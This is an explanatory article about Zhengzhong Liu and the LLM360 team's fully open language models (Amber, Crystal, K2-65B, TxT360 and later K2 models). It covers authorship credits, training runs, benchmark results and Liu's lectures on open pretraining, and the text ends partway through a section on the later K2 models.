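# Zhengzhong Liu and the team behind LLM360 at the MBZUAI Institute of Foundation Models

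## Liu's career and the team's move from Petuum to MBZUAI

Zhengzhong Liu, who often goes by Hector, leads language model training at the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), the model-building arm of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He is best known for LLM360, a series of language models that a team from MBZUAI, the company Petuum and several American universities began releasing in December 2023. Most of the cost of building such a model comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large text collection. Pretraining takes weeks or months, during which engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a fault. Researchers can also compare checkpoints to find out when a model picked up an ability or memorised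 a passage.

Developers mostly keep that record to themselves, so anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model, but not the training data or the code. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) checked 14 earlier models for seven kinds of disclosure and saw a drift towards secrecy. The developers of GPT-J had disclosed all seven in 2021, while those of Mistral and Yi disclosed none in late 2023. In response, the team set up LLM360 to publish fully open models, which it calls "360-open", with their weights, training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. The team acknowledged a precedent in Pythia, a family of models whose developers had released 154 checkpoints earlier in 2023. The first LLM360 model, Amber, did not fully meet the team's own standard. The team published 360 checkpoints but had failed to save the optimizer states, the running averages that a training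 algorithm needs to resume smoothly.

### From event semantics to engineering

Liu earned degrees in computing and business administration at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, and worked there with Qin Lu on problems such as telling apart people on the web who share a name. Liu then completed a master's and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, both under Teruko Mitamura and Eduard Hovy. A mirror copy of Liu's résumé gives only one year for each stage, with 2007 for Hong Kong, 2012 for the master's and 2014 for the doctorate. These look like starting years. Liu proposed the doctoral thesis in October 2018, and the finished version, *Diving Deep into Event Semantics* (Liu 2024), is dated 12 August 2024. By then Liu had worked at Petuum for five years, and the first LLM360 models had been out for eight months.

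The thesis is about event semantics, the study of how texts describe things that happen. Readers can easily tell that two news reports concern the same storm, that an explosion was part of a longer attack, or that a trial matters more to an article than a war it mentions in passing, but these judgements are difficult for programs. During an internship at Google in 2015, Liu worked on a small part of the problem called verb phrase ellipsis, where a program has to work out, for example, what the father did in "His wife also works for the paper, as did his father". Liu cleaned one of the datasets for this task and released it to other researchers. From 2015 to 2017, Liu also helped organise the event track of the Text Analysis Conference, a yearly competition in which research groups run their systems on the same data.

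Petuum hired Liu as a research scientist in May 2019 and made Liu head of engineering in May 2022, with a team of around 20 engineers. According to the résumé, Liu then took two posts at IFM in November 2024, as director of its Silicon Valley lab and as head of technology for the institute. The second post includes aligning research across the labs in Silicon Valley, Paris and Abu Dhabi. Other documents support the main entries. The speaker biography for Liu's talk *TxT360 WORCS* (2025) lists the Silicon Valley directorship and gives the Petuum post as a former one. In a December 2023 press release, Cerebras (2023), the chip company that supplied the computer for one of the first two models, quoted Liu as "Head of Engineering at Petuum and LLM Team Lead at MBZUAI". The résumé omits the MBZUAI role, which Liu held while employed at Petuum, about a year before taking up the IFM posts.

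### Texar, Forte and Stave

Before LLM360, Liu worked on open-source tools for handling text. Three of them are modular, built from parts with standard connections so that a developer can replace one part without rewriting the others. Texar, first published in 2018, supplied such parts for systems that generate text. Forte let developers chain tools into a pipeline. One component might find the names in a document and another the events, each storing its results in a form the next could use. Stave let users annotate text by hand and define what kinds of things to mark.

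Liu reports working on Texar's interface design and some of its basic modules, and is thirteenth of 16 authors on the 2019 paper, with Zhiting Hu first. Liu led the development of Forte, designed the main functions of Stave, and is first of 17 authors on the 2020 paper about this work. The last three are Mitamura, who was Liu's thesis adviser, and Xing and Hu, who were connected with Petuum.

A chapter of the thesis describes how Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon used the tools to study when people regard two reports as being about the same event. For example, tropical storm Richard hit Honduras with winds of 70 miles an hour and reached Belize as a hurricane with winds of 90, which could be counted as one event or two. The group extended Forte and Stave to show two articles side by side, then paid 46 crowd workers to link matching events across 198 pairs of articles. About a third of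 the 4,282 links joined events that were only partly identical. The group released the dataset under an open licence.

Xing later grouped these tools and others into an open-source programme called CASL, for "Composable, Automatic and Scalable" machine learning. In *About Me*, Liu described it as an umbrella for a production and industrial AI platform. So by 2023 Liu had several years' experience running open-source projects with people who later built LLM360, including Hu, Xing and Bowen Tan, a co-author on Texar. These projects contributed people and working habits to LLM360 more than code, and the team pretrained Amber using lit-llama, a framework from outside the group.

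For the last research chapter of the doctoral thesis, Liu tested all 360 Amber checkpoints on Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes who a pronoun refers to. In "Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, so she gets the harder cases," "she" is Sarah, but changing "harder" to "easier" makes it Maria. Liu then traced which internal connections the model relied on for a handful of such sentences, and how those connections changed during training. This pilot study needed intermediate checkpoints, which open-weight developers do not release.

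### Eric Xing and the 28 authors

Eric Xing connects Carnegie Mellon, Petuum and MBZUAI. Xing has taught at Carnegie Mellon since 2004, co-founded Petuum in 2016 and became president of MBZUAI in January 2021. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), Xing confirmed holding both the professorship and the presidency and called such dual appointments standard practice for international scholars. It is less clear how long Xing stayed active in Petuum's management. A biography from GESDA, a science foundation in Geneva, uses the past tense to describe Xing as the company's founder, chairman and chief scientist. Qirong Ho, Petuum's other co-founder and its chief technology officer, also joined MBZUAI, as an assistant professor, according to bepress' *About Qirong Ho*.

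Liu had worked with Xing before joining Petuum. In 2016 Hu, Xuezhe Ma, Liu, Hovy and Xing published *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, which won an outstanding paper award at the main conference in computational linguistics. Hu and Xing later co-authored the LLM360 paper, and Ma worked on TxT360, the team's open pretraining dataset. In the thesis, Liu thanks Xing for "making these projects possible", referring to CASL and LLM360.

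The paper that launched LLM360 has 28 authors. By the affiliations under their names they divide like this:

| Affiliation in the 2023 LLM360 paper | Authors |
|---|---|
| MBZUAI only | 13 |
| Petuum only | 7 |
| Petuum and MBZUAI (Liu) | 1 |
| Petuum and University of Southern California (Willie Neiswanger) | 1 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 3 |
| University of California San Diego | 2 |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 1 |

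MBZUAI accounts for half of the list, counting Liu, and Petuum for nine names. The university's people worked on LLM360 from the start, so it is hard to describe it as a company project that the university later took over. Petuum's share was still substantial. Six of the first ten authors, including Liu, had a Petuum affiliation, and Liu thanks all eight of the other Petuum authors as colleagues in the thesis acknowledgments. The table understates Carnegie Mellon's role, because it lists Xing under MBZUAI alone and doesn't show that Liu and Aurick Qiao, the second author, both did their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon.

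### Reading the credits

Liu is listed first among the 28 authors. In computer science, the first author has normally done the largest share of the work or coordinated it, and the last is often the senior researcher who heads the laboratory or secured the funding, which fits Xing here. This is only a custom, and some teams list people alphabetically or mark several as equal contributors. With dozens of authors, first place doesn't show whether that person designed the model, managed the engineers or wrote most of the text, and the middle positions carry very little information.

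A paper's corresponding author handles questions from readers. Teams often choose a leader or someone senior with a permanent address, so the label is weak evidence of leadership, and not having it tells us nothing about whether someone led the work. A contributor list is better evidence because it ties names to tasks, such as data, training or evaluation, and sometimes shows who led each. But the team writes the list, usually after some negotiation, and a heading like "pretraining" can include people who spent anywhere from two weeks to two years on the task. The list also seldom records who decided what to build or who found the computing time.

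The title page of the 2023 paper gives only author order and affiliations, with Liu listed first. Other evidence also suggests that Liu led the project. Cerebras gave Liu's title as "LLM Team Lead" in the month of the release, and in the résumé Liu claims to have led staff and outside contributors through data collection, training and release. Both descriptions come from Liu or a partner in the project, but the Cerebras one dates from the time and was not written for a job application. Together, they are good evidence that Liu ran the project, but much weaker evidence of who did which technical work.

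Jais, an Arabic language model from 2023, shows why the distinction matters. Liu's 2025 speaker biography lists it as a project Liu "spearheaded", but the résumé entry for the original Jais paper lists Liu fifteenth of 22 authors, behind Neha Sengupta and 13 others. Liu may well direct the newer Jais work at IFM, as the résumé states, but the author list doesn't support the idea that Liu led the first version.

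### Into the Institute of Foundation Models

Sources disagree about when IFM began, largely because MBZUAI announced its launch twice. On 17 October 2023, the university wrote in *Innovation accelerated* (2023) that it "has launched" the institute as a hub for scientists building large reusable models. This was two months before LLM360 appeared. On 22 May 2025, MBZUAI (2025) again announced "today's launch" of IFM, this time with a new lab in Sunnyvale, California, alongside previously announced labs in Paris and Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI's invitation described the event only as the launch of the Silicon Valley lab, but IFM gives May 2025 as its launch date.

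Liu's starting date of November 2024 is consistent with both dates, since the institute had existed for a year and the California lab had not yet opened to the public. Liu claims only to have helped found that lab, not IFM as a whole. In *Hong (Dekyi) Liang*, MBZUAI credits the institute's establishment to Liang, the university's vice president and chief of staff, who led the effort and oversees the running of the French and American labs.

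LLM360 moved gradually from Petuum to MBZUAI, and the credits in successive announcements are the best guide to when. The December 2023 release came from Cerebras and Petuum "in partnership with MBZUAI". By 30 May 2024 the university came first, when MBZUAI's *Large language model K2-65B launches globally* (2024) announced the team's 65-billion-parameter model "in collaboration with Petuum and LLM360". A month later, however, MBZUAI's *LLM360* (2024) still put Petuum first. An undated university page, MBZUAI's *Institute of Foundation Models*, already lists LLM360 among IFM's projects but mentions only its two 2023 models, so it probably dates from before K2-65B. The May 2025 announcement describes LLM360 as an IFM initiative and does not mention Petuum.

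Most of the Petuum group stayed with the work for at least the first part of this period. Seven of the nine Petuum-affiliated authors from 2023 also co-wrote the K2-65B paper of January 2025, with Liu again as first author. The other two are Mark Schulze and Qiao, who had been Petuum's chief executive and now works at the data company Snowflake, according to Snowflake's page *Aurick Qiao*. Authorship alone doesn't show how many of the seven took jobs at IFM.

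The last change was to where the team published its models. It had distributed its work through an LLM360 account on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models. By late 2026 that account held no models or datasets, only an undated notice in which LLM360 says it "has moved to IFM" and keeps the old page so that existing links still work. The models are now published under IFM's name, on a page where IFM still describes LLM360 as "an open research lab".

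## Who led Amber, Crystal and K2-65B

Liu is first author of the papers on Amber and K2-65B, the team's two general-purpose models of 2023 and 2024. Tianhua Tao is first author of the paper on Crystal, a model for text and code, and Liping Tang of the one on the TxT360 dataset. Only Liu and Xing are on all four author lists.

| Release | Made public | Authors | First author | Last author | Liu's place |
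|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | December 2023 | 28 | Liu | Xing | 1st |
| Crystal | December 2023 | 11 | Tao | Liu | 11th |
| K2-65B | May 2024 | 25 | Liu | Xing | 1st |
| TxT360 | October 2024 | 17 | Tang | Xing | 16th |

### Amber

Amber has 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team copied the architecture of LLaMA-7B, which Meta had released in February 2023, and followed Meta's training settings as closely as it could. It combined public collections of text, mostly web pages and program code, without further cleaning. It shuffled the 1.26 trillion tokens, divided them into 360 equal chunks and saved a checkpoint after training on each one. The cluster of 224 A100 GPUs processed about 582,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the whole run would take about 25 days.

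In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues compared the results with those of other models on four standard tests. ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
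|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 1.26 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 30.8 | 34.0 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1.0 | 50.9 | 77.8 | 35.7 | 34.3 | 49.7 |
| Crystal | 1.38 | 47.0 | 72.0 | 48.8 | 35.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 | 53.1 | 77.7 | 43.8 | 39.0 | 53.4 |

Amber scored 4.5 points lower than LLaMA-7B on average, although it was trained on more text. The team mainly blamed the data, because Meta had not described its dataset in enough detail for anyone to copy it. The team also acknowledged that its own mistakes could have lowered the scores.

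One mistake reduced the precision of Amber's early checkpoints. During training the software kept the model's weights as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, but a bug made it save those checkpoints in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds only two or three. Anyone who resumes training from one of those files starts with rounded weights. The team found the bug during the run and saved all later checkpoints at full precision.

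The run also broke down on four of the 360 chunks, where the training error came out as "not a number". The team skipped them, tried them again later with the same result, and then reused the first four chunks to complete the schedule. The missing optimizer states may have contributed, because the optimizer started from scratch whenever the team resumed training. But the same chunks failed wherever they came in the order, so the data may also have been faulty.

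Liu later discussed these problems openly in a talk. Student notes on the talk, *Guest Lecture 2* (Trangia, Irby and colleagues, 2025), list Amber as the "first model with lot of bugs". They also record that the team had found models stored at the wrong precision in two public training frameworks, including lit-llama, which the team had used for Amber.

Despite its faults, Amber let the team study how a model memorises text. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 passages from each chunk of training data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage, and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced correctly. It reproduced all 32 for more than 1% of the passages. That share grew during training, and each checkpoint did best on the text it had seen most recently.

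### Crystal

The team released Crystal, originally called CrystalCoder, together with Amber. The 2023 paper covers both models and does not credit people separately for each, though it thanks Natalia Vassilieva, Joel Hestness, William Marshall and Bhargav Kanakiya of Cerebras for their contribution to Crystal. All four later co-authored *CRYSTAL* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which gives a full account of the model.

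This author list, with Tao first and Liu last, is the clearest sign of the four that Liu supervised research someone else led day to day.

Tao and colleagues wanted to make one small model good at both language and programming. Meta had built Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, which made it worse at ordinary language. Tao's team mixed language and code from the start. The first phase used 345 billion tokens, about 5% of them code. The second used 927 billion, 63% of them code, and a final "adaptation" phase used about 110 billion, mostly Python and web code. Training took 37 days on 16 Cerebras machines.

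When the share of code jumped from 5% to 63% in the second phase, Crystal's HellaSwag score fell from about 71 to 67 within the first 1,000 steps and took around 70% of the phase to recover. The team later thought it should have added code more gradually. Crystal probably also had a precision problem, since Trangia and colleagues noted that a hardware upgrade at Cerebras had changed the numerical precision midway through training.

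The adaptation phase raised Crystal's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from 23.9% to 28.4%, but lowered most of its language scores. The gain disappeared after fine-tuning, which is further training on example instructions and answers. The fine-tuned model scored 33.3% with the adaptation phase and 34.1% without it, and Tao and colleagues concluded that the phase had not been worthwhile. The team had apparently already released the adapted version, since its scores match those in the 2023 paper.

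Crystal's best result was on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. The model stayed near that level throughout the first phase, then climbed to 48.4% in the second, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 46.4%. The team suspected that learning code had improved the model's general reasoning. Testing this would require repeating the second phase without the code, which the team did not do, citing limited computing resources.

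It is unclear how many checkpoints the team released. The 2023 paper gives 143, while the 2024 paper gives 136 in its abstract and 152 in its introduction.

### K2-65B

K2-65B, also called K2 Diamond, is about ten times the size of Amber. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) called it the first fully open model of its size. It is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

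Liu, Bowen Tan and Hongyi Wang are the paper's first three authors and, with Xing, its corresponding authors. Tan and Wang, who were both at Carnegie Mellon, had also worked on Amber and Crystal, as had Tao and Zhiqiang Shen. Tan and Wang are therefore the most likely technical leads after Liu, but the paper has no statement of roles, and nothing in it shows which parts of the project they ran.

Pretraining had two stages. The first covered 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from a public collection of filtered web pages. The team repeated some sources to give them more weight, using Wikipedia six times, and books, patents and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange three times each. The second stage covered 69 billion tokens. For this stage, the team raised the share of mathematics from 1% to 40% and quadrupled the length of text the model could process at once, to 8,192 tokens.

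The team trained K2-65B on 480 A100 GPUs for about 100 days. Hardware failed almost every week, and a single broken GPU stopped the whole job, so the team kept 32 spare GPUs ready and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The team promised in the paper to publish every intermediate checkpoint, but it released only 140 of the 380 it saved because each takes up more than 100 gigabytes. It did release the training code, the logs and the exact order of the training data.

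The training error, or loss, usually falls gradually but sometimes jumps. Most of these spikes in the K2-65B run did little harm. They tend to come with very large gradients, which the optimizer uses to change the weights, and the software caps these, so the model barely changes. Two spikes lasted for more than 100 steps, however. Some gradients during those spikes were small enough to pass under the cap, and the model got worse. Each time, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained past the problem.

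The team also published a set of damaged checkpoints from each spike for other researchers to study, with normal ones from the same points in training for comparison. According to LLM360's *K2 Spike 2*, the first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints, and the second began at checkpoint 186 and lasted about eight. Those 34 checkpoints cover roughly 130 billion tokens, almost a tenth of the run, although the paper states that the team let training continue for "a few steps" after each spike. Dealing with the two spikes took an extra 30 days and 129 megawatt-hours of electricity, while the main run used 431 megawatt-hours.

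In the lecture, Liu reported seeing spikes at 65 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. This is slightly oversimplified, because Tao and colleagues had seen some spikes, though few major ones, early in the training of Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model.

The team's best-known claim about K2-65B is that training it took 35% less computation than training Llama 2 70B. A standard estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

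- K2-65B: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³
- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³

The first figure is 35% below the second, so the claim holds up. Most of the difference comes from using 30% fewer tokens, and the rest from the slightly smaller model. The calculation leaves out the second stage, and including it would reduce the saving to 32%. It also leaves out the 30 days spent on loss spikes. If the GPUs were in full use during that time, as the team assumes in its energy estimate, the saving drops to about 11%. But Meta's token count also excludes failed runs, so 32% is the fairer comparison.

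K2-65B's saving in computation only matters if the model is about as good as Llama 2 70B. Liu and colleagues wrote in the abstract that it "rivals" Llama 2 70B, but other descriptions go further. In the student notes, K2 "can beat" Llama 2, and the heading of the model's page, LLM360's *K2*, describes it as "outperforming Llama 2 70B". Middle East AI News' *Powerful open-source K2-65B LLM costs 35% less to train* reported that it was ahead in mathematics, coding and medicine.

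The paper's results support only the weaker word. K2-65B averaged 57.20 across 21 scores and Llama 2 70B 57.11, which is effectively a tie. K2-65B was ahead on eight of the 21, including all four for coding and two of the three for medicine. It was slightly behind on both mathematics tests, even though the paper's introduction claims "superior mathematical reasoning". The paper also lists MedQA, a medical exam, among K2-65B's wins, but K2-65B scored 53.7 and Llama 2 70B 56.2. The students' wording may not be exactly what Liu said, but the team itself chose the heading on the model's page.

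The checkpoints also showed that a model can lose abilities during training. K2-65B's overall score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose almost steadily, but some individual answers got worse. One problem was to count the children in a park with 6 girls and twice as many boys. The team divided the training run into six equal parts and tested 20 checkpoints from each. Nineteen of the checkpoints from the fourth part answered correctly, but only four from the last part did. The team found no clear pattern in such errors and presented them as an open problem for other researchers.

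The team also fine-tuned K2-65B into a chatbot, K2 Chat. The first version gave safe answers to only 3% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Six expert annotators and a contracted team of 54 then wrote more than 50,000 harmful requests for safety training, with help from language models. The training raised the figure for cyberattacks to 57%, and the average across all the safety tests from 52% to 77%. The share of safe responses to prompt injection, in which a user's message gets the model to ignore its original instructions, rose only from 55% to 57%.

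### TxT360

While K2-65B was training, the team was still building its own dataset, *TxT360*, which it released in October 2024 (Tang, Ranjan et al., 2024). Tang, an engineer at MBZUAI, is first author, followed by Nikhil Ranjan and Omkar Pangarkar. Liu is second to last, before Xing, in one version of the citation and after Xing in another. Either order suggests that Tang led the work and that Liu had a senior role.

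TxT360 combines 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 14 smaller sources such as scientific papers, court documents and Wikipedia. Text in such a collection is often repeated, because a website may reuse one privacy policy on thousands of pages and successive snapshots contain the same articles. Heavy repetition wastes computing time and makes a model more likely to memorise text. The team therefore used global deduplication, searching all the sources together for copies and keeping only one of each. It also removed near-copies, such as policies that differ only in the company name.

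The FineWeb paper, about another web dataset, had reported that models could do worse after global deduplication than after deduplication within each snapshot, and suggested that global deduplication removed too much good text. A respected article may have many copies because people keep reposting it, so many copies can be a sign of quality, although boilerplate gets copied too.

The team solved this by recording how many copies of each document it had found before deleting the extras. Anyone training a model can then repeat the better documents and keep one copy of the rest. With K2-65B, the team could only repeat whole sources, such as Wikipedia, but these records let it choose individual documents. The deduplicated text is about 5 trillion tokens, and Middle East AI News' *LLM360 project empowers pre-trainers with huge production ready dataset* reported that the team's recipe for repetition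 expands it to more than 15 trillion.

The team reported that a simple version of this mix did well against earlier datasets, but it fell behind a competing dataset, DCLM-baseline, on MMLU. In *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, an online discussion started by the user hankcs, the team described training two 8-billion-parameter models, one on part of TxT360 and the other on part of DCLM-baseline. After about 800 billion tokens, the model trained on DCLM-baseline scored around 36 on MMLU, while the one trained on TxT360 still scored close to chance. The two did about equally well on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. In version 1.1 of *TxT360*, the team added a selection of the best web pages, which it chose with a model that scores each document's quality and format.

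## What Liu teaches about open pretraining

In 2025 Liu gave three public talks on how to build a language model and why to do it openly. On 20 February Liu gave a guest lecture in a University of California San Diego course on data systems for machine learning. *Building LLMs*, a talk for a New York University course that spring, covered much of the same material. Liu also gave an invited talk on TxT360 at a workshop on synthetic data at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

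The slides from the two lectures are the best evidence of Liu's views. The notes by Trangia and colleagues, 11 students on the San Diego course, add some detail but contain mistakes. For instance, they recommend the smallest possible microbatch (the amount of text a GPU handles at once), whereas Liu recommended the largest.

Later talks focused more on world models, which simulate an environment instead of producing text. In *Towards A Blueprint for Open Science of Foundation Models*, a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Liu and Xiang planned to introduce the institute's "open-source ethos" before turning to world models. MBZUAI's *Open and Scalable* (2026) lists Liu for a technical talk on open models at UC Berkeley on 20 February 2026, followed by a panel on world models and agents.

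### The open kitchen

Liu's case for openness starts with a problem labeled "Broken Collaboration" in the slides. Companies own most of the training pipeline, including the slow and expensive parts, while academics have little access to the resources or the knowledge. Results also change with small variations in the setup, and evaluation is difficult. Researchers therefore struggle even with what Liu called "the first step", reproducing and comparing each other's models.

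Liu's remedy is to run model development like a restaurant with an open kitchen, which has three requirements:

- **Transparent:** developers show how they cooked the food as well as serving it. The food stands for the model's weights.
- **Accessible:** anyone can get the materials, with no paywall in the way.
- **Reproducible:** developers provide the recipe, the intermediate steps and the cookware, meaning the training software, so that others can repeat any step. There is no "secret sauce", such as training on the test questions.

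*K2-V2* (2025), the team's paper on a 70-billion-parameter model released that December, added a scientific argument for openness. Research groups often get very different results from the same method of further training, and the team suspects that unseen differences in the pretraining data are the cause. If a model quickly becomes good at mathematics, outsiders without the data can't tell whether the method worked or the model had already seen many similar problems. The team also argued that an open model must be strong, because experiments on a weak one reveal little about advanced abilities.

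People outside the team share part of this view. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay argued that science and society need fully open models.

### Studying a run without repeating it

Few universities could repeat a large training run, even with all the data and code. Training K2-65B took 480 GPUs about 100 days. Liu argues that most researchers don't need to do so, because they can study the record of the run. They can compare checkpoints, look up the statistics for any stage, or read how the model's answers to the same prompts changed. Engineers training their own model can use the same record to check whether theirs is behaving normally.

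The lectures included two studies of this kind that needed no new training. In one, the team found that different checkpoints of Amber tend to memorise the same passages, confirming an earlier finding from Pythia. In the other, the team measured how well each layer of Crystal could predict emotions at four points in training, and found that more layers could predict them as training went on.

Checkpoints also let researchers run some experiments with much less compute. A researcher can start from one, change the next portion of data and compare the result with the original run. Each of Amber's 360 data chunks contains about 3.5 billion tokens, and at the team's reported speed, training on one takes 224 GPUs about 1.7 hours. That is less than 400 GPU-hours, which many university groups could probably afford. Training K2-65B on a similar number of tokens would take about 3,000 GPU-hours.

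This approach can't test decisions made at the start, such as the architecture or the first few hundred billion tokens of data. The team could not afford to find out whether code had improved Crystal's reasoning. A single run also doesn't show which results are due to chance, a serious gap given Liu's warning about small variations. Nobody can resume Amber's training exactly, because it lacks optimizer states.

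The answer works well for questions about how a particular model developed, and partly for questions about the effects of small changes. But people without a large cluster still can't reproduce the whole model. The students say accessibility also requires that reproduction be "economically feasible". Liu's slide doesn't include this condition, and K2-65B would fail it for most academics.

The team has since gone further by training models for some of the comparisons itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, released that September, four of which share the same 22 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The team trained the 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models on identical batches of text at every step, and did the same with the 7-billion and 32-billion ones. Outsiders can therefore compare models of different sizes without wondering whether the data caused the difference.

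At the launch, MBZUAI (2026) quoted Liu telling developers they could "verify every claim we make along the way". Xing made a similar promise about reproducing results (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). But a day later, Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026) found the promised training data still missing, so the release did not at first meet Liu's second requirement. By November the team listed 21.6 terabytes of training data. For the later training stages, the team provides only the software that generates the data. Anyone checking those stages would have to pay to regenerate the data, and would probably not get exactly the same text.

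### Planning a training run

Liu begins the practical part of both lectures with a scenario in which a boss wants a training proposal by the end of the day and hopes to beat GPT-4 next week. Liu then works through what the proposal needs.

The first step is to decide what the model is for, and to write down the tests it should pass and the scores it should reach. The team then chooses whether to aim for the best possible model, the most performance per dollar, or the lowest total cost, including the cost of running the model. A smaller model trained for longer can be cheaper overall because each answer costs less to produce.

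To estimate what a budget will buy, Liu uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs and extended to large ones:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants estimated from the small runs. More data increases D, and better data changes B and β. Liu warns that fitting the formula itself takes a lot of compute, and that noise in the small runs can make its predictions unstable.

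Liu divides data preparation into five tasks under the name WORCS, which also appears in the title of the ICLR talk. The tasks are weighting documents, organising them into batches, rewriting them, creating synthetic text and finding sources. Weighting includes removing bad documents, which means giving them a weight of zero, and deduplication, which lets the team choose how often to repeat each text.

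The safe amount of repetition is uncertain. Liu cites experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters, in which four passes over the data worked almost as well as new text. Repetition may harm larger models after fewer passes. Liu says K2-65B "seems fine" after three or four repetitions of some sources, but the team had no run without the repetition to compare it with.

Liu recommends using the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and adjusting its dimensions to suit the hardware. Nvidia's chips multiply matrices fastest when the dimensions are multiples of 8 or 16, and Liu suggests a vocabulary size divisible by 64. Both vocabulary sizes in *K2-Horizon*, 64,256 and 250,624 tokens, are divisible by 64. Liu also warns against judging designs only by the number of calculations they need, since Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, needs fewer but seemed to run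 more slowly in practice.

The next settings are the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each change to its weights, and the learning rate, which controls how large those changes are. Small batches give noisy updates, while very large ones waste computation because the extra text barely improves the update. Trangia and colleagues recommend settling the batch size before tuning the other settings. Liu tests settings on a small model and uses mathematical rules to transfer them to the large one.

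The small tests aren't always conclusive. Before training the largest K2-Horizon model, the team tried halving the batch size on three small models. Training loss fell by about 3% to 5%, but loss on text held back from training fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% on two of the models and rose by 0.1% on the third. The team still halved the large model's planned batch size, to 34 million tokens.

Liu also recommends planning for faults by keeping spare machines and skipping the batch of data when the loss jumps. Software faults can be harder to notice. The team found that Megatron, a public training framework, used the 16-bit BF16 format to number the positions of tokens. Between 1,024 and 2,048, BF16 can hold only every eighth whole number, so many neighbouring tokens ended up with the same position.

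Finally, the team has to reserve enough machines for evaluation during the run, because a model can go wrong for a long time before anyone notices. Liu called having too few for K2-65B an "embarrassing lesson". He also advises reading samples of the model's output, since multiple-choice tests are easy to run but can miss that a model no longer writes sensibly.

### Why most decisions come before launch

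"Once the model training launches, you have little control," Liu told the San Diego students. Changing the architecture or vocabulary usually means starting again. The learning rate normally rises at the start and then falls over the rest of the run, so engineers need to know in advance how much data they have. A small difference in loss can noticeably change the final test scores, according to the students' notes, and few teams can afford a second attempt.

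Some control remains. When data arrives late, Liu advises raising the learning rate again at the start of a new stage. The team did this with the largest K2-Horizon model, changing the data mix after 7 trillion tokens. As with K2-65B, the team could also rewind the run, and it went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times. In one stretch, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times and got through only after engineers went back to an earlier one.

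The settings in *K2-V2* show how the team plans the learning rate, batch size and amount of data together. AdamW, the training algorithm, does two things at each step. It adds an update to the weights, scaled by the learning rate. It also shrinks the existing weights slightly, by the learning rate times a setting called weight decay. Older updates fade, so the final weights are a kind of running average of all the updates. The averaging timescale estimates how much of the run this average covers:

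timescale = batch size ÷ (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens)

For K2-V2, the calculation goes as follows:

- Shrinkage per step: 0.00015 × 0.05 = 0.0000075
- Number of steps: 12.25 trillion ÷ 9.8 million = 1.25 million
- Timescale: 1 ÷ (0.0000075 × 1.25 million) ≈ 0.107

If the learning rate had stayed at its peak of 0.00015, the last tenth of the run would have supplied about 61% of the average that makes up the final weights. It supplied less than half because the team lowered the rate along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. The team had planned to lower the rate to zero, but progress stalled when it dropped below 1% of the peak, so they held it at 1% for the rest of pretraining.

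So by the last tenth, the updates were tiny and the old ones had almost stopped fading. If the curve spanned the whole run, the last tenth supplied only about 1% of the average, and the second half about 57%. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the timescale is "only a nominal measure" because it ignores changes in the learning rate.

The simple reading works better for the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, because the team kept its learning rate at the peak until pretraining ended:

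| | K2-V2 | K2-Horizon 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (million tokens) | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Total tokens (trillions) | 12.25 | 21.92 |
| Timescale | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| Share of average from the last tenth of pretraining | about 1% | about 63% |

The timescale still helps engineers carry settings from a small test to a much longer run. If they double the amount of data, for example, they can halve the weight decay to keep the timescale the same. The K2-V2 team instead found the best timescale on small models and then reduced it in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. In the small tests, a badly chosen timescale had also made loss spikes more frequent.

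## Who led the later K2 models, and how open and safe they are

The team signed its papers on K2-V2 and K2-Horizon as the "K2 Team", so neither paper has a first author. Each ends with a list of who worked on what, and in both lists only Liu and Xing appear under "Concept, Design, and Leadership". This is the most direct evidence that Liu leads the work.

### Credits and continuity

Xing appears nowhere else in either list, but Liu is also credited with technical work. Liu's K2-V2 credits cover pretraining data, training and fine-tuning. The K2-Horizon credits cover data for two stages, pretraining engineering, evaluation, and a method for generating text faster.

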